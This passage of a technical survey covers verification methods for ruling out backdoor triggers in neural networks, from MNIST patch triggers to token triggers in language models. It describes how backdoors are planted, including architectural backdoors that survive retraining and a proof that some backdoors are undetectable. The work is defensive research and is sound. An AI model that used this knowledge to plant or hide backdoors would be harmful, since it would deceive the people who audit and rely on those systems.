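A trigger as Wurm and Pham and Sun define it also differs from a shared $\delta$ because it writes the same values over every image, so the change varies from image to image. If a pixel is 0.2 in one image and 0.9 in another, writing 0.5 over it adds 0.3 to the first and subtracts 0.4 from the second, which no shared $\delta$ can do. The two kinds of attack coincide only where the original pixels are the same across images, as in the black corners of most MNIST images.

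A preparation step makes the block fit the additive method exactly. The verifier first stamps a block of mid-grey pixels (0.5) on every image. It then lets each of those nine pixels change by up to 0.5, by the same amount in every image, and keeps all other pixels fixed. The results are exactly the images that carry some 3×3 trigger at that position. Earlier work on patches that can differ for each image, such as *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), also starts by describing the set of images the attacker can produce and then propagates interval bounds from it.

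It isn't obvious whether a block gives looser bounds than a faint change to the whole image. In a fully connected MNIST network whose weights are all of similar size, the input to a first-layer neuron ranges over about 9 units for a 3×3 block and about 49 for a change of up to 8/255 in all 784 pixels. In a convolutional network with 4×4 filters, the range for a neuron that covers the whole block is about 9 units, compared with about 1 for the faint change. However, the block leaves most other first-layer neurons constant. Zeng and colleagues report no test of a block with free pixel values.

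The program also gets simpler when the attacker has one target label $y^*$. An image resists the trigger if at least one other label is certain to beat the target. Let $a_{ij}\cdot S+b_{ij}$ now be a lower bound on label $j$'s lead over the target when the image carries the trigger $S$. The first three lines of constraints reduce to

$$a_{ij}\cdot S + b_{ij} \;\le\; \tau q_i \qquad\text{for every } j\ne y^*.$$

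To flip image $i$, the attacker must make all of these bounds zero or less, and $q_i$ can be 0 only when this holds. The variables $h_{ij}$ are no longer needed, so 100 images need only 100 binary variables.

The population theorem also holds here, since its proof works for any set of allowed perturbations. It covers all 676 positions without a correction, because the worst combination of position and pixel values is fixed before anyone draws the sample. The auditor solves one program per position and takes the lowest certified share.

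Suppose an auditor wants to rule out a trigger that succeeds on at least 90% of images from other classes. Such a trigger would fail on at most 10% of them, so the probability that it fails on 19 or more of 100 random images is below 0.5%. If the program certifies at least 19 images at every position, the auditor can rule out such a trigger for that target label with this risk of error. The test needs 100 image analyses per position. Pham and Sun's sequential test needed at least 95 in their worked case, one for each group, because verifyX must analyse at least one image before ruling out a position.

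The new test counts each image that resists the trigger, whereas verifyX returns only a verdict on each group. It still needs bounds tight enough to certify those 19 images under the same trigger. If the solver can find an average of two triggers for which none of the bounds rules out a flip, as it does for A, B and C, adding more images of the same kinds won't help.

### Adjusting the bounds for all the images together

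Only better linear bounds can improve on the integer program's result. Banerjee and Singh's verifier, RACoon, obtains them by adjusting the slopes of the ReLU neurons' lower bounds for several images together.

A variation on images B and C shows why this matters. Suppose the margin of C is $t-0.4$, as in the version where the other label scores 0.6, and the margin of B is $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9-t)-0.3$. With a slope of $\alpha$, the lower bound for B is

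$$\alpha(0.9-t)-0.3.$$

Taken alone, B's bound is best at $\alpha=0$, where it never falls below $-0.3$; at $\alpha=1$ it can fall to $-0.4$. But with $\alpha=0$ the solver can choose $t=0$, where the bounds for both images are negative. With $\alpha=1$ the bounds are $0.6-t$ and $t-0.4$. Their average is 0.1 for every $t$, so at least one is always positive, which proves the pair safe even though this slope is worse for B alone.

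RACoon searches for such averages. It gives each image a weight $\lambda_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. If the weighted average of the margins' lower bounds is positive for every $\delta$, no single $\delta$ can make all the images fail. When each pixel can change by up to $\epsilon$, the smallest value of this average has a simple formula:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i c_i \;-\; \epsilon\sum_p \Big|\sum_i \lambda_i L_i[p]\Big|.$$

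Here $c_i$ is the lower bound for image $i$ without a perturbation, and $L_i[p]$ is the bound's coefficient for pixel $p$. Both depend on the slopes. If a change to a pixel raises the bound for one image and lowers it for another, their coefficients partly cancel inside the absolute value. Bounding each image separately would take the absolute values before adding across images, so nothing could cancel. RACoon uses gradient-based optimisation to find weights and slopes that make the result large. It doesn't have to find the best ones, because any valid choice that gives a positive result is a proof.

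A batch of $k$ images has $2^k-1$ possible subsets, too many to optimise in this way. RACoon first removes the images that pass on their own. From the rest it selects the few, usually no more than ten, that came closest to passing, and adjusts the bounds for small subsets of them. It then uses all the bounds in an integer program like that of Zeng and colleagues. The number of binary variables still grows only with the number of images times the number of labels, and Banerjee and Singh prove that the result is never less precise.

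Each test used 20 MNIST images or 10 CIFAR-10 images, and the results are averages over ten random sets. The table gives the lower bound on accuracy, in percent, for some of the networks. IBP, COLT and DiffAI are training methods meant to make robustness easier to prove.

| Network and training | Largest change per pixel | Each image separately | Zeng and colleagues | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
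| MNIST, ConvSmall, ordinary | 0.08 | 38.5 | 48.0 | 54.0 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, COLT | 0.15 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 85.5 |
| MNIST, IBPMedium, IBP | 0.20 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall, ordinary | 1/255 | 52.0 | 55.0 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, IBPSmall, IBP | 6/255 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig, DiffAI | 3/255 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |

Across all 14 settings, RACoon raised the bound by 3 to 22 points over the earlier method. Part of this gain may come from adjusting the slopes at all, which neither of the other two methods does even for single images. In a separate test on pairs of images, however, adjusting the slopes jointly ruled out a shared perturbation for one pair on each of four networks, while adjusting them separately failed on all four.

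RACoon took 2 to 12 seconds per set, and the earlier method took about 1 to 3.5 seconds. If checking a block takes about as long as checking a faint change, an audit of 676 positions at 12 seconds each would take a little over two hours for one batch and one target label.

RACoon would not remove the false alarm on image A, because it adjusts the lower slopes of ReLU neurons and that alarm comes from the upper bounds. Banerjee and Singh suggest combining RACoon with branch and bound, which would make it complete for ReLU networks, but they leave this to future work. They also note that RACoon doesn't scale to networks trained on large datasets such as ImageNet. Xu and Singh (2024) write in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* that RaVeN, another verifier from Banerjee and Singh's group, is also more precise than the method of Zeng's group.

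### Training a network to resist shared perturbations

Xu and Singh's method, CITRUS, trains a network so that a verifier can more easily prove it resistant to perturbations shared across images. Existing training methods protect each image against its own worst perturbation, a stronger requirement that reduces accuracy on clean images.

In each training step, CITRUS takes a small batch of images and computes a harmful perturbation for each one. It then trains the network to classify each image correctly under the perturbations computed for the other images, but not its own. The training also covers a small box of similar perturbations around each one used. A perturbation that harms only one image doesn't help an attacker who needs it to work on most images, so the network doesn't have to use capacity to resist it. Training time grows with the square of the batch size, because CITRUS pairs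 every image with every other.

On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the network trained with CITRUS classified 63.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 52.8% for the best earlier method for provable robustness. Its certified accuracy under shared perturbations was 39.9%, slightly below the best earlier result of 41.6%. When Xu and Singh added each image's own perturbation to the training, clean accuracy fell to 50.2% and certified accuracy hardly changed. CITRUS had the highest clean and certified accuracy in three of their five settings.

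By contrast, the best network adversarially trained against universal perturbations had a clean accuracy of 94.9% but a certified accuracy of only 1.5%. It may still be robust in practice, but the verifier can't prove it.

The certified figures come from RACoon, which Xu and Singh ran on groups of five test images, averaging the results. This average is a valid lower bound for the whole test set. It is conservative because it lets the attacker use a different perturbation for each group, and larger groups could only raise it.

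CITRUS can't help someone who has to check a finished network. A developer could train against triggers in the same way, by computing harmful pixel values for a block on each image and training the network to withstand them on the other images. Xu and Singh tested only small changes to the whole image, and they warn that a network trained this way may give a false sense of security if an attacker can tailor the change to each image.

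## What do the verdicts mean in practice?

An UNSAFE verdict comes with a trigger that anyone can test, but it doesn't show how the weakness arose, since both poisoned training data and ordinary training on clean data can cause it.

### Triggers in clean networks

For example, Pham and Sun found two triggers on a clean tanh network, for the target labels 2 and 5, when their search required a success rate of at least 80%. They report none at 90%, so these two triggers probably work on between 80% and 90% of images.

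Sun and colleagues trained clean versions of their four MNIST networks and repeated the search with the same settings. On the smaller fully connected network, VPN found a trigger that caused 57.3% of test images to be classified as 2. The same trigger caused 68.2% to be classified as 2 on the larger fully connected network. About a tenth of the test images already show a 2, so the rates among the other digits are closer to 52% and 65%.

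Pham and Sun tentatively attribute their triggers to universal perturbations. The first layer of a fully connected network shows how one block of pixels can affect so many images. The block has the same pixel values on every image, so it contributes the same amount to a given neuron's input each time. If the layer has only 10 neurons, all the information about the image passes through 10 numbers, and the trigger can shift all of them. When the shift is large compared with the differences between images, most images end up with the same label.

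In a convolutional network, the trigger block affects only the first-layer neurons whose inputs overlap it. This may be why the triggers VPN found on clean fully connected networks didn't work on the clean convolutional ones. Sun and colleagues also think triggers in clean networks depend on the network's structure.

MNIST itself may contribute. Pixels near the edge are black in almost every image, and training changes a weight in proportion to the pixel value it multiplies. The weights on those pixels therefore stay close to their random starting values, so a bright block there can have an effect that training never corrected.

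### Tampering or weakness?

An UNSAFE verdict alone is not enough to conclude that somebody tampered with the network, because clean networks can also receive one. The trigger's success rate doesn't reliably distinguish poisoned networks from clean ones either. Planted triggers usually work on nearly every image, but a verifier may find a different trigger from the planted one. VPN's trigger worked on just over 30% of images for the poisoned traffic-sign network and 57.3% for the clean digit network, so any threshold between these rates would misclassify both.

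Finding poisoned images in the training set would be much better evidence. It is also a clue if the trigger works on a network with a different structure trained on the same data. VPN's triggers from poisoned digit networks passed this test, working on 39.9% to 81.1% of images, while those from clean networks did not. But that comparison involved only a handful of triggers, and an auditor needs the training data to run the test.

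Wurm cites a proof by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. A fast, sound verifier for that kind of backdoor would never clear a network that has one. It would also have to return UNKNOWN or UNSAFE for nearly all honestly trained networks, because otherwise its verdicts would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which the proof rules out.

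The other reading is that the network has a real weakness, whoever is responsible for it. This better fits the formal definition, which requires only that a trigger exist. For someone who relies on the classifier, a small sticker that makes it label 80% of digits as 2 is a problem either way.

The trigger's origin mainly affects what to do next. If the trigger was planted, the user has reason to distrust the supplier and the training data. If it arose naturally, Pham and Sun suggest investigating the network further and perhaps improving it with robust training. However, their comparison of training methods couldn't show whether robust training helps against triggers.

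### Triggers that no image can carry

A search over continuous pixel values can also return a trigger that no image file can contain, as in Wurm's example with a single trigger pixel. He suggests that this may explain why methods that reconstruct triggers by gradient search often produce patterns nobody planted. However, his example network was built from a logical formula, and he tested no trained networks.

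Rounding probably has little effect on triggers for ordinary greyscale images. Rounding a pixel to the nearest of 256 levels changes it by at most 1/510, or about 0.002. If a first-layer neuron's weights on the nine trigger pixels are no larger than 1 in magnitude, its input changes by less than 0.018. A trigger that works on most of 10,000 images is unlikely to fail on many of them after rounding, though one that barely reaches the required success rate could drop below it. Rounding is more likely to matter for inputs with only a few permitted values, such as pure black-and-white images.

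If a trigger fails after rounding, the verifier has to keep searching or return UNKNOWN. SAFE verdicts don't have this problem.

### Which attacks does a SAFE verdict cover?

A SAFE verdict covers triggers of one shape, with the same pixel values at the same position on every image. It applies however the attacker planted the trigger, because the verifier never uses the training data. Some attackers poison only images that already belong to the target class, so that a person inspecting the training set sees no wrong labels. Pham and Sun point out that this doesn't affect their method. Editing the weights directly doesn't affect it either.

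An attack on a single class requires a separate check. In Pham and Sun's example, a face-recognition system mistakes Bob for Alice, the manager, when Bob wears the trigger, and recognises everyone else correctly. Such a trigger fails on most images, so an ordinary SAFE verdict doesn't rule it out. On MNIST, a trigger that turns every 3 into an 8 succeeds on only about 11% of the images that aren't 8s.

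Checking each source class separately covers this attack, but for ten digits it means checking 90 pairs of source and target instead of ten targets. Proofs may also be harder to find, because images of the same digit resemble each other, so one trigger is more likely to work on all of them.

The fixed position is a more serious restriction outside the laboratory. When a car approaches a stop sign with a sticker on it, the sticker moves across the camera image, grows and changes brightness. The verdict covers a particular block of pixels that works wherever it appears, because that block also works at any one position. But the verdict may not cover a trigger that works only when it is on the sign, because a fixed position in the image falls on the sign in some photographs and on the background in others.

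A proof also applies only to the version of the network that the verifier analysed. Attackers can put a backdoor in the network's structure, such as an extra branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights of such a network and retrained it on clean photographs. Afterwards, the backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary BadNets backdoor worked less than 2% of the time.

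A verifier that can handle every operation in the network analyses an extra branch in the same way as the other neurons. However, a compiler or export tool may change the network after the check. Childress and her co-authors name such differences, along with the difficulty of scaling to larger networks, as obstacles to formal verification. The auditor should therefore verify the exported file that will run, if the verifier can read it.

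### Larger patches, unknown shapes and blending

If the user doesn't know the trigger's shape, Pham and Sun suggest verifying against a larger square that covers it. This is sound at positions where a single image rules out every trigger in the square. Where it takes several images, the result may not cover a smaller trigger, because the square puts the same pixels on every image, while a smaller trigger leaves each image's surrounding pixels unchanged.

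A different encoding avoids this problem. For each pixel $j$ in the square, let the input on image $I$ be

$$(1-m_j)\,I[j] + p_j, \qquad 0 \le p_j \le m_j \le 1,$$

where all the images share $m_j$ and $p_j$. If $m_j = 0$, the image keeps its own pixel. If $m_j=1$, the trigger overwrites it with the value $p_j$. Every shape that fits inside the square corresponds to some choice of zeros and ones, so a proof for this system covers all of them at once, and the constraints are still linear.

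The same encoding covers blending, even if the user doesn't know the strength $\alpha$ of the blend. Setting $m_j=\alpha$ and $p_j = \alpha x_j$ gives exactly the blended pixel $(1-\alpha)I[j]+\alpha x_j$. The verifier can treat $\alpha$ as one more unknown, with an upper limit if the blend covers a large part of the image. Pham and Sun tested only triggers that fully replace the pixels, so it is not known how often the verifier would produce a proof for blended triggers.

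Larger patches loosen the bounds, which makes an UNKNOWN verdict more likely. The encoding above adds to this because it has two unknowns per pixel, or 50 for a 5×5 block.

Real triggers also become more common as the patch grows. An attacker could draw a small 7 in a patch covering a quarter of an MNIST image, and classifying the image as a 7 would hardly be an error. If the patch covers the whole image, any picture of a 7 that the network recognises is a trigger for label 7, so the correct verdict is always UNSAFE. The auditor has to choose a patch large enough to cover plausible triggers but too small to change what the image shows.

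### Triggers that change with the image

Pham and Sun's method doesn't cover triggers that vary freely from one image to the next. It can be adapted to some of them if the variation follows a known rule, such as a particular image filter or a rule for choosing the position. This requires constraints that describe the stamped pixels as a function of the original image.

Some attackers make the trigger look like light reflected in a window, which is much harder to describe and can spread over the whole image. The verifier would need the reflection's location, and the many affected pixels would make the bounds loose. Pham and Sun regard the threat as limited, because such triggers are often less effective and the published results for the reflection attack are hard to reproduce. These attacks may improve, so that is a weak reason to rely on a SAFE verdict that doesn't cover them.

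If the trigger may be completely different for each image, the images share no unknown, so the auditor can only check the local robustness of each one. If the verifier proves that 20% of the images in a set resist every possible 3×3 block at every position, then no attack with such blocks can succeed on more than 80% of that set, even if it tailors the block to each image. This guarantee is stronger than ruling out a shared trigger, and usually harder to prove.

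### Real numbers and the deployed network

The proofs so far assume real-number arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a proof about the real-number version of a network need not hold for the floating-point version that people run.

Rounding can cause errors in both the verifier's calculations and the network's. Sound rounding addresses the verifier's errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. DeepPoly uses it, and so does PyRAT, which applies it to every operation (*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, 2024). With three decimal places, for example, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, and multiplying that by three gives 0.999 to 1.002. This interval is wider than necessary, but it contains the correct answer, 1. PyRAT offers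 sound rounding only on CPUs, and users can turn it off for a faster analysis.

PyRAT's intervals enclose the values the network would compute in exact arithmetic. GPUPoly, the verifier in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), is also designed to cover the network's own rounding. A floating-point sum can depend on the order in which the terms are added, so GPUPoly widens every term slightly to allow for different orders. This doubles the memory it needs and more than doubles the number of operations.

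It can also make the bounds too loose to prove much. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested GPUPoly on five image classifiers that used 32-bit numbers. The standard version could prove almost nothing on four of them.

Murray instead calculates the effect of the network's rounding separately. His method uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how quickly the lead of the correct label can shrink as the image changes. If the image may change by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$, the lead can fall by at most $L\varepsilon$. To allow for rounding, the method requires a larger lead, roughly

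$$\text{lead} > L\varepsilon + D,$$

where $D$ limits how far rounding can change the lead anywhere within that distance. On most of the networks he tested, this extra requirement cost few certificates. It cost more on CIFAR-10, but measurements from a more precise run of the network recovered most of the loss.

Murray also checked whether rounding invalidates ordinary certificates in practice. On three normally trained networks, he searched for images that contradicted a certificate at the usual values of $\varepsilon$ and found none, so rounding seems to matter little for such networks. But someone checking for backdoors can't assume that the network was trained normally, so a proof for an audit should include a bound on the rounding error.

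Murray tested small changes to whole images, but the same idea works for a shared trigger. In the version of the three-image example where the other label scores 0.6, that label leads the target by at least 0.1 on image B or image C, whatever the trigger's value. If rounding changes each score by at most $d$, it changes each lead by at most $2d$. So if $d$ is less than 0.05, the other label still wins on at least one of the two images, and the proof holds for the floating-point network. To apply this test, verifyX would have to calculate the smallest possible lead instead of only checking whether its constraints have a solution.

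Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its number formats and the order of its operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines how well existing software verification tools can do this. An UNSAFE verdict is easier to confirm because the auditor can test the trigger on the deployed program.

### From digit classifiers to larger systems

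The networks in these experiments are small, and the strongest claims apply to the smallest of them. The table gives the largest network for each kind of result. The parameter counts for Pham and Sun's networks are calculated from the layer sizes.

| Result | Largest network | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that no trigger works on every image in a fixed set (Pham and Sun) | 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | 2.9 million |
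| Statistical proof that no trigger reaches a 90% success rate (Pham and Sun) | 5 layers of 50 neurons | 50,000 |
| Trigger found by direct search (Sun and colleagues) | 6 convolutional layers | 140,000 |

The smallest version of Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, has 7 billion parameters, about 140,000 times as many as the largest network with a statistical proof. Verifiers have since decided robustness questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each question concerned a single image.

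Verification time depends on the size of the images as well as the network. A 3×3 block covers about 1.1% of an MNIST digit. On a 224×224 colour photograph, a block covering the same share measures 24×24 pixels and has 1,728 unknown values instead of nine. It also fits in 40,401 positions instead of 676. verifyX took 21 seconds per position on its largest MNIST network. At that rate, checking one target label for the photograph would take almost ten days on similar hardware, and a network for photographs would need more time per position.

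Many current systems are transformers, which are difficult to verify for another reason. In a fully connected or convolutional network, the weights are fixed, so the input to each neuron is a linear expression. A transformer's attention layers also use softmax to calculate weights from the input, then multiply them by other values that depend on the input. The verifier needs linear bounds for both the softmax and these products, and each set of bounds adds some looseness. Wurm's results on the difficulty of the trigger question don't cover transformers, because they assume piecewise linear activation functions and constant weights. Researchers are still working on transformer verification, for example in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026).

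### Token triggers in language models

In a language model, a trigger can be a short sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Verifying the model then means determining whether some sequence of a given length produces the attacker's chosen behaviour when added to every prompt on a list. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to prove that a language model has no such trigger.

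Brute force would work in principle for a single-token trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an auditor could try each token at a fixed position in every prompt and drop it as soon as it fails on one prompt. With 100 prompts, this takes at most 10 million tests. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the result is an exact proof for those prompts. There are 10 billion possible two-token triggers and $10^{15}$ three-token triggers, so longer triggers need a method that can rule out many at once.

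The methods for images don't transfer easily to language models. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a verifier could search a continuous region that contains all these lists. But most points in that region, such as the average of two tokens' lists, don't correspond to any token. This makes Wurm's warning about continuous searches much more serious for text than for pixels with 256 levels. The auditor must also define success for a whole response rather than a single label.

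Most current research on these triggers is experimental. To locate the mechanism behind a trigger, *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features. Its triggers are harmless and only make the model switch to another language. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies how to remove unknown triggers by further training. Such methods may find or weaken a backdoor, but they can't prove that none remains.

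*BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that gives guarantees for language models, but only for one prompt at a time. It calculates lower and upper limits on the probability that the model's response meets a requirement. It starts with the empty response and builds a tree of possible continuations, running the model once for each partial response it extends. The limits are valid after every step, and the gap between them never widens. To check for triggers, an auditor would have to repeat this for every combination of trigger and prompt.

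Other guarantees concern adversarial suffixes, which an attacker adds to the end of a prompt. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calculates the probability that SmoothLLM, a defence that runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt, stops such an attack. The calculation assumes that the attack fails once a certain number of the suffix's characters have changed. Someone checking for an unknown trigger cannot confirm this assumption in advance.

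*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses certificates that hold for every suffix up to a certain length. Checking only the maximum length isn't enough. For example, a defence that deletes the last two tokens stops every two-token suffix but can fail against a one-token suffix, because it then also deletes the last token of the original prompt.

A certificate of this kind could also help against shared triggers. If it holds for more than 10% of the prompts on a list, no suffix within the certified length can succeed on 90% of them. However, the guarantee would cover only triggers at the end of the prompt, and only when the model runs with its defence.
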